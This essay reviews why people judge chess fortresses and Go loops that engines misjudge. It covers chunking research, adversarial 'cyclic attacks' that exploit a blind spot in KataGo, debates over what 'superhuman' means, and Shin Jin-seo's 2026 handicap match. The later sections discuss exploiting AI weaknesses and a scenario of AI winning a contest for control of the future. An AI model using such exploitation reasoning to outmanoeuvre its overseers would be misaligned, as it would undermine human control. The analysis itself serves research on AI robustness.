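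Later work also corrected the result for random positions, finding that stronger players do recall slightly more. Gobet and Simon reviewed 13 experiments, and in all but Chase and Simon's own, the strongest group recalled more than the weakest. The advantage was about one piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with five pieces in real positions. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found that experts recalled more in 49 of 55 experiments, in fields including music, programming and sport. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results. Chunking can explain this small advantage, since shuffled pieces still form a few familiar patterns by chance, and experts know more of them.

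The original theory was less able to explain how players memorised several boards. *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes a chess master who practised until he could recall nine positions at once, with as many as 160 pieces correctly placed. Seven chunks of four or five pieces would account for only about 35. Gobet and Simon proposed that experts also have templates, which are large patterns with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and open slots for details. A template usually corresponds to a type of position from a familiar opening. A player may need hours to learn one, and a master probably knows several thousand.

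### How people limit their search

Patterns can also reduce the number of moves a player has to examine. *Using Plans in Chess* (Wilkins, 1979) describes PARADISE, a program built to test how far knowledge could replace search. Its many hand-written rules each linked a pattern on the board to a plan, and the program looked only at moves that served one of its plans. It typically examined tens of positions, yet it found winning combinations up to 19 half-moves deep.

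PARADISE had no depth limit, so its search presumably ended when it ran out of plans to try. An alpha-beta engine always has another legal move to examine, even when no move makes progress. In a fortress, a program like PARADISE might stop early because it had no plan for breaking in. But Wilkins designed it for sharp tactical positions, and an empty list of plans would be evidence of a draw only if its rules covered every way to break in.

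*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes that people, too, can search through types of position instead of moves. Templates let a player think about which types might arise and leave the exact moves for later.

Pertti Saariluoma, a Finnish psychologist, studied what players include in their mental picture of a position. In *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking* (2001), he argues that the size of memory and the format of what it stores cannot explain what a player thinks about. Two players might hold the same number of chunks in memory and still think about different things. *Apperception and imagery in blindfold chess* (1998) reports five experiments in which people played without seeing the board. They remembered the parts of a position that mattered to the play much better than the rest.

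This helps explain why the Penrose Institute's position is easy for people. Black has about 20 bishop moves at each turn, and all of them just put a bishop on another dark square, where it attacks nothing. An engine treats these as 20 different moves, but a person who thinks of them as a single move has almost nothing to calculate.

People do search, and they search further as they improve. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. They fitted a model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by a weighted sum of simple features, such as unfinished rows, and searches ahead along the most promising lines. At each move it also omits some features at random, to imitate inattention. It predicted 41% of the moves in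 games not used for fitting.

Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points. By the model's estimate, 36 of those points came from deeper planning, 46 from fewer oversights and none from better feature weights. A thousand users of a phone version also planned further ahead as they gained experience, but their feature weights improved too. The best-fitting planning depth was four to six moves, counting both players' moves. This is probably too high, because the model often kept searching after its choice had settled, and a version that stopped earlier gave lower estimates.

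Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study by van Opheusden and colleagues in the long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be hard to separate. In the study's memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that these players recognise features faster and can therefore evaluate more positions in the same time.

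Engines look much further ahead than people, so planning depth cannot explain why people do better on certain positions. People's shallower search does suggest that they judge these positions without calculating to the end. The strongest cyclic attacker captured the loop about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. If people look no further ahead in Go than in four-in-a-row, an amateur who saved the loop would have to see the danger some other way, such as by counting liberties.

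The model of van Opheusden and colleagues is a small chess-style engine that scores positions with a weighted sum and searches a tree of moves. It would presumably misjudge a fortress as the old chess engines did. Yet it predicts people's moves well, which suggests that in ordinary play people rarely need whatever lets them recognise a fortress.

### Chunking and chess engines

Chunking is a reasonable explanation for the older chess engines' failures. Their weighted sums included terms for material and pawn structure, but nothing that represented a closed position as a unit. A master probably sees the eight white pawns in Penrose's position as one or two chunks. Ravenek's test for a continuous chain of pawns in effect gave his program one of the master's chunks.

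The explanation works less well for later engines. Crystal had extra code for fortresses, and AlphaZero had learned patterns from self-play. Both contained far more information about patterns than an engine that scores positions with a weighted sum, but each misjudged about half of the Penrose set.

Players' chunks are also tied to particular squares, so a composed wall in an unusual place should match few of them. A person who relied only on stored patterns would then have trouble with the positions that Penrose composed. A chunk can make the wall easier to see, but it does not establish that nothing can get past it.

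### Why chunking fits Go programs badly

KataGo's network plays strongly even without search, which shows that it is extremely good at recognising patterns. Its convolutional layers also apply the same calculation at every point on the board, so its patterns should depend less on location than a chess master's do. If expertise consisted only of chunks, KataGo should be better than an amateur at judging unfamiliar groups.

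KataGo's mistakes on loops look more like a familiar pattern applied where it does not belong than a missing pattern. If loops were like random positions, in which its knowledge no longer applies, KataGo would lose its advantage over weaker players, but the recall experiments suggest that it should still play about as well as they do. In nearly all of those experiments, experts kept a small lead on random material. On loops, KataGo apparently does worse than amateurs. A missing pattern would also leave its evaluation uncertain, but the evaluation is often confidently wrong.

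People make mistakes of this kind too. In experiments on the Einstellung effect, chess players looked for the fastest win in positions that also contained a slower, familiar one. Many found the familiar solution and missed the better one. They did no better than players three standard deviations weaker who saw a version without the familiar solution. Stronger amateurs may have made the same kind of mistake in the endgame positions where they blundered more often than weaker ones. If KataGo counts a loop's liberties more than once, as Wu suggests, that would be a similar error, since that way of counting is correct for almost every other group.

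The mistakes found in research on human experts parallel KataGo's failure. But that research doesn't explain why people recover so easily from this particular error once someone points it out, while KataGo kept making it after training on many examples.

### Arguments that hold at any size

People may be applying a general argument instead of recognising the position. For a fortress, the argument is that nothing can get in. More exactly, let F be a set of positions with the stronger side to move, and suppose the weaker side can answer any move from a position in F with a reply that leads back to F. Once the game reaches F, the weaker side always has a legal reply, so it can never be checkmated.

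In Penrose's 1994 position, F can be the set of all positions in which the sixteen pawns stay where they are, White's king is below them and Black's pieces are above them. Black cannot capture anything or move a pawn, and White's king always has a safe square. Checking one move by each side is therefore enough to prove the draw, and the proof would be the same length on a board twice as wide. The hard part is thinking of F, which an ordinary search never does because it examines individual positions rather than describing sets of them.

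In Go, a group of stones that forms a loop has a single set of liberties, which are the empty points next to any of its stones. Each point counts once, however many stones touch it. This definition does not depend on the group's size or on whether it closes into a ring.

The beginner's rule for ladders is another argument of this kind, since it holds at any length.

Such arguments give the right answer in these positions, but there is little direct evidence that people reason this way. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes research by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang on concepts such as the "bad bishop", a bishop that stands on the same colour of square as several of its own pawns. Two positions can both contain a bad bishop and look nothing alike. Lane and Chang argue that knowledge of such concepts partly explains why experts remember positions better. This is evidence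 that chess players have abstract concepts, but it doesn't show that they use them to prove anything about a position.

The two explanations can be combined. A person who sees a wall of pawns as one unit has much less to check than someone who considers sixteen pawns separately. Chunks would then make the argument short enough to work through in one's head, but the person would still need the argument to reach the conclusion.

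### The selection objection

Some of the difference between people and engines may come from how the examples were collected, since people also fail on unfamiliar patterns. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) compared experts who specialised in different chess openings. On positions from their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. Players therefore lose much of their ability outside their speciality, even though the rules and general principles are the same.

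People who collect positions to show how humans and engines differ leave out the ones that both find hard. Penrose composed his positions because he expected people to see the draw, and columnists choose fortresses that their readers will understand. A list chosen this way would show people doing better than engines even if people were no better at judging unusual positions in general.

The objection is weaker in Go. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker to win and did not reward it for finding positions that people consider easy. The pass attack, the cyclic attack and the later gift attack all came from this kind of training, and a person can easily explain what KataGo should have done in each case. But the attackers were weak players, and the traps a weak player can learn to set may also be the easiest for people to understand. Three types of attack are also too few to support a general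 conclusion.

Researchers have also put more effort into finding engines' mistakes than people's. An attacker can play a frozen copy of KataGo millions of times until it finds a weakness. No one can do this to a person, who would get tired and learn from the losses. If it were possible, an attacker might find positions that nearly every strong human player gets wrong and a simple program gets right.

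Selection can explain why the known examples favour people, but repeated games have confirmed that the errors are real. Selection also cannot explain why KataGo kept making these errors after training on similar positions.

### Discovered motifs and professional Go in 2026

Two papers from 2026 are about what people can learn from engines. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write small programs that test whether a position has some property, such as a dangerous passed pawn. They kept a property if it occurred more often in 100,000 positions that Stockfish scores as better for the player to move than in 100,000 that it scores as worse. They then used these properties to explain why Stockfish rates one move above another.

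Researchers measured how well an explanation carried over to new positions, including some that resembled positions with the advantage but lacked it. On this measure, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly for explanations and 29.6% with the new method. Many of the direct explanations relied on incidental details, such as a pawn on a particular square. Fifteen titled players chose the new method's explanations in 60% of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error includes 50%.

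The work shows that a program can find some reusable concepts, though most of its explanations generalized poorly. It does not test whether Stockfish uses these concepts, as Press and Golubev acknowledge. It also reveals little about fortresses, because Stockfish's evaluations determined which positions counted as good, as they do for puzzle collections. The method would be more relevant if it used positions with known true results and looked for a property that separates those Stockfish gets right from those it gets wrong.

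*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines professional games from 1980 to 2026. It measures tension, defined as how strongly the groups and disputed areas on the board depend on one another. Tension began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its earlier level. Professionals now leave more fights unresolved at once, as the engines do.

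That is a change in style in ordinary games, and it does not show whether professionals judge loops differently from engines. The measure also depends on KataGo's estimates of who will own each point. Cerioli and colleagues checked these estimates against Leela Zero, but Leela Zero also has trouble with loops, so the check would not reveal an error that the two programs share.

### A test that would separate the explanations

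A decisive experiment would give people and engines the same positions, chosen by a program instead of a person. For Go, the program could generate loops that vary in size, number of liberties, and the groups inside them. For chess, it could generate random walls of pawns. The positions would have to be simple enough for an exact solver to establish the result.

Half of the walls in a test should have a gap that lets the stronger side in, and half of the loops should be safe to leave alone. Otherwise, someone who called every locked position a draw would get a perfect score without checking anything. Berliner's pawn ending is a good model because adding one pawn to each side turns a win into a draw.

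The participants should include novices, club players and masters. Some novices would first learn about one kind of loop or wall and then face kinds they had not seen. The two explanations predict different results.

| Comparison | If people rely on stored patterns | If people use a general argument |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large loops or walls | Worse on unfamiliar sizes | About equal |
| Chess positions flipped left to right | Worse | About equal |
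| Kinds not seen during teaching | Close to guessing | Nearly as good as on the kind taught |
| Masters and club players | Large difference | Small difference |

The third comparison matters most because AlphaZero has already failed a version of it in which one family of fortresses was withheld. If novices who had studied other walls could correctly judge fortresses from that family, stored patterns would not explain their success well. If the novices failed too, people and engines would be more alike than the well-known examples suggest.

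If the selection objection is right, people's advantage should shrink or disappear once nobody has picked the positions for them. Asking some participants to think aloud, as de Groot did, would help show how they reach their answers, which is still in doubt. Saying that the rook has no open file is an argument, but a player who says that the position looks drawn may only be recognising it.

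## Whether these engines count as superhuman, 2023 to 2026

KataGo is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games, but Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, used the cyclic attack to beat a customised version of it in 14 of 15 games. People who accept both facts still disagree about whether the program is superhuman, because they define the word differently.

### The 2023 dispute

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, explained the attack to general readers. Its author first wrote that Go was no longer "solved". Readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for chess or full-size Go. The author changed the title, but people still disagreed about how strong the engines were.

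Under one definition, a program is superhuman if its Elo rating is higher than any person's. A commenter cited the estimate by Wang and colleagues that KataGo passes this mark at about 128 playouts (search steps) a move and is at least 500 points above it at 512 playouts. By the Elo formula, the best human would score about 5% against an opponent 500 points stronger.

The post's author cared about the match score instead. A player wins by knowing things the opponent doesn't, and the score is the same wherever that knowledge came from. A program is superhuman in this sense only if it would score more than half against every person, whatever method that person uses. The definition therefore depends on the program's worst result, while the rating definition uses its average result against the methods people normally use. This is like exploitability, except that only human opponents count. The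 trained adversary's 97% score against KataGo therefore doesn't show that KataGo falls short of this definition, but Pelrine's wins do.

A commenter called the post's framing misleading because Pelrine's strategy came from a program that had taken a lot of computing power to train. The author replied that anyone preparing to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer, and would still get credit for winning with a move the computer had found. The commenter thought the credit would be doubtful if the player had trained a program on millions of games against an exact simulation of Carlsen. The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of lines, so the computer has to supply a general idea that the player applies to new positions, as with any other strategy.

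Pelrine's games support the author's point, because Pelrine carried out the attack without computer help and had to adapt it to each game. But nobody can practise against a frozen copy of a human champion, so the match-score definition applies a standard to programs that people have never had to meet.

Ratings have a problem too, because they rely on the assumption that a player who does well against a strong opponent will also beat weak ones. Tony Wang, one of the researchers behind the attack, wrote in the comments that a person who did as well against the world's top-ranked player as the adversary did against ELF OpenGo would be among the top 250 in the world, yet the adversary loses to novices.

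Results can also depend on which positions the players agree to avoid. The researchers' transformer program lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after falling behind in a complicated corner pattern that other Go programs also misplay. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Li agreed to avoid the pattern in a rematch, and the program won.

The match-score definition is also much harder to confirm, since a program may be unbeaten only because nobody has attacked it properly. KataGo already did not meet this definition before anyone knew about the cyclic attack.

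### Stockfish and superintelligence

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* sets a stricter standard, under which an engine must understand the game better than all humans in all situations. Stockfish fails this standard if it misjudges a single fortress that people judge correctly, even if the mistake never loses it a game.

The essay acknowledges Stockfish's strength. It gives the engine a rating of 3700, against Carlsen's record of 2882. At those ratings, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, probably from two draws. This estimate is an extrapolation, because engines get such ratings mostly by playing one another. The essay also mentions that Komodo, a weaker engine, beat Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down.

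Here is how some of the results described earlier bear on each definition.

| Result | Higher rating than any person | No person can beat it | Better judgment in every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's strength in ordinary games | Strong support | Weak support | Weak support |
| The trained adversary's wins against KataGo | Little effect | No direct effect | Evidence against |
| Pelrine's wins | Little effect | Disproof | Evidence against |
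| Stockfish's wrong score in a fortress | No effect | No effect unless a person can win by it | Disproof |

The essay's author assumed that Stockfish's thousands of contributors had almost certainly tried to remove the weakness. A commenter replied that fortresses are fairly rare and have not been a priority for the developers. If the commenter is right, the weakness reflects the developers' priorities more than the limits of chess engines.

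The author conceded that the fortress problem could probably be fixed, but thought it pointed to a deeper flaw, that engines evaluate positions piece by piece and not as a whole. The author's example was composed studies a couple of hundred moves long, in which people can see the solution because every move is forced, but there are too many branches for a computer to search. The author named no specific study or engine test, so this is weaker evidence than the fortresses.

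Another commenter accepted the point about fortresses but said it didn't justify the title, and suggested "Dominant doesn't mean perfect", which describes the evidence better. The essay's standard would also mean that no chess player has ever been the best in the world, because even a champion misjudges some position that a weaker player gets right.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game. He had said beforehand that nobody could now beat AI without a handicap, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two were worth trying (Lee Ha-young, 2026, *2점 깔고 도전합니다*, on the Korean news site Insight).

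In a two-stone handicap game, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move, and White gets only half a point in compensation. White normally gets 6.5 points in Korean tournaments. If that is fair, moving first is worth 6.5 points, and passing on the first move loses 13, because it turns a 6.5-point advantage into a 6.5-point disadvantage. A two-stone handicap is equivalent to Black moving first and White then passing, so it is worth 19.5 points to Black, or 19 after White's half point.

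Published estimates are slightly lower. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) put the advantage at about 17 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo* (Hong Kong Economic Journal, 2026) reported that Shin began the third game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. That percentage presumably came from an engine and assumed two players of equal strength, so it did not estimate Shin's chances against KataGo.

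Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during Shin's turns. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* states that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 GB of memory. However, a language model wrote that brief, and it places the second game at the Korean Go association, while Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*, places it in a television studio. The hardware claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and no report appears to name the KataGo network used.

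The 20-second limit probably did not weaken KataGo to anything close to human level. At the speed Wang and colleagues reported for high-end consumer hardware, it could make up to 55,000 visits in that time. The actual number depends on the network and the graphics cards, but was probably far above 512.

Shin resigned the first game against KataGo after 245 moves, Lee Bok-jin (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that KataGo opened with a very unusual move, which Shin took as a sign that the program was set up to exploit him. Morse said Shin then played too cautiously, felt he had to catch up, and started a fight in the centre that he could not win.

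In the second game, Shin chose the flying dagger opening, which could help him even if KataGo played it correctly. It fills a large part of the board with moves he had memorised from studying KataGo, which left the program less room to catch up. According to Yangcheng Evening News, Shin said he came under heavy pressure in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points.

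Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, without any fierce fighting. According to Morse, he deliberately gave up small amounts of his lead to simplify the position, which left him fewer chances to make a large mistake.

### The size of the gap

If Shin started both of his wins about 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained 14 points on him in one and 7 in the other. Three games are too few to estimate the gap precisely. With two wins in three, Shin's true chance of winning a game at this handicap could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

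Morse compared the result with casual games on the Fox Go server, where the Chinese program FineArt gives professionals two stones and wins about 90% of the time. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. So Shin probably had a better chance than a typical professional has against FineArt. His strength may explain this, but he also had far more time than the minute per move that is usual in those games, and faced a different program.

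KataGo's settings may have helped him too. It normally looks for moves that work against an equally strong opponent, which can be the wrong approach when it is behind against a weaker one. KataGo also has a handicap mode, which it learned from games between copies with unequal amounts of search. In this mode it plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is unlikely to answer correctly. Morse said the organisers had toned down some of these features. They may turn the mode on next year and let KataGo search during Shin's turns.

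Other people had beaten KataGo before Shin did, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it and leaves the handicap out of its headline. Pelrine had won with the cyclic attack, and others had won informal handicap games. A forum thread, *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, mentions a two-stone win by the professional Choi Cheolhan. Another, *Besu poji besu way to go?*, reports that Nakane Naoyuki won a three-stone game in a 12-game match. Cheon claims only that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with two stones.

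### Why the match differs from the cyclic attack

Shin and Pelrine both beat KataGo, but Shin needed a head start, which he protected with very strong play. Pelrine won without one, and even won after giving the program nine stones. When Lantz asked whether the known weakness had played any part in Shin's wins, Morse said it was "not at all part" of them.

In Shin's wins, KataGo correctly rated itself as behind from the start but could not gain enough points. In the cyclic games, it wrongly rated itself as winning almost to the end. Shin's wins are therefore not evidence of a position that KataGo misjudges and people find easy.

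The match is evidence about the average gap between KataGo and the best human in ordinary play, so it is relevant to the rating definition. It matters little for the match-score definition, because a win with a two-stone handicap does not show that a person can beat the program on even terms. The cyclic attack is evidence about KataGo's worst-case play, and knowing the average gap would not have helped anyone predict the attack.

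The two measures can be far apart. Morse thinks KataGo's overall strength is within one stone, or about 14 points, of a perfect player who does not know which mistakes KataGo tends to make. The cyclic adversary has learned to exploit one of those mistakes, and it usually beats KataGo by a far larger margin.

Morse finds such attacks uninteresting. He expects that many more exist, but he thinks they show little about Go, since developers can train KataGo on whatever positions an attacker finds. He compares searching for them to searching for mistakes in Shin's play, which he says would also succeed but would be rude. The comparison works for ordinary mistakes but is less convincing for the cyclic attack, because nobody has found a way for a novice to beat Shin.

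He also says the well-known attacks no longer work. That is probably right for the attacks KataGo has trained on, but not necessarily for new ones.

### From board games to other AI systems

The essay on Stockfish argues that AI could remain worse than people at some tasks and still defeat them in a fight for control of the future, just as Stockfish beats people who understand fortresses better. Its example is an AI that outperforms people at everything except ARC-AGI 2, a set of reasoning puzzles that were very hard for AI systems at the time.

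The Go attack suggests a less one-sided contest, because a weaker player used the gap to win. Which comparison fits depends on whether people can steer events towards situations an AI system handles badly. Pelrine could do this against KataGo, and Nakamura against Rybka. Neither case shows how easily people could do it outside a board game, where they may not know the system's weaknesses or have a chance to practise.

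The 2023 post instead takes the attack as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, a proposal by some AI safety researchers that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. Go seemed a favourable case because liberties and living groups are simple and central to the game, and the author had been certain that strong programs would learn them reliably. A commenter added that if a natural concept is one that learners are drawn to, KataGo should not have settled on something that matches liberties almost everywhere and differs only in rare shapes.

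David Wu replied that there may be two simple concepts, the set of a group's liberties and a total that adds up each stone's liberties separately, which he suspects KataGo uses. The set is more elegant mathematically, but the total is easier to compute because it doesn't require tracking which points have already been counted. Programmers often make the same mistake by forgetting to mark visited places in code that explores a network. If Wu is right, which concept a system learns depends on its design and on how often its training data distinguishes the two. That weakens the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, since richer data might still lead a system to the human concept.

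Commenters also disagreed about whether the flaw was specific to one program. One who had thought so changed his mind after Tony Wang described similar misjudgments in other Go programs, and noted that image-recognition networks also tend to share weaknesses. Wu had also seen the errors in another program, MiniGo. He did not know whether a transformer would do better. The later attack on one suggests that changing the design is not enough, at least in Go.

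One commenter saw the episode as good news because researchers had used AI to find a weakness that developers could then remove. The post's author was less sure. KataGo might have one or two faults that more training would fix, or every repair might leave it open to another attack, which the author said would be very worrying. The repairs tested up to 2024 fit the second possibility better. Even if more training can remove each known fault, someone has to find it first. In Go, that took a research team with unlimited access to the program, and only games were at stake.
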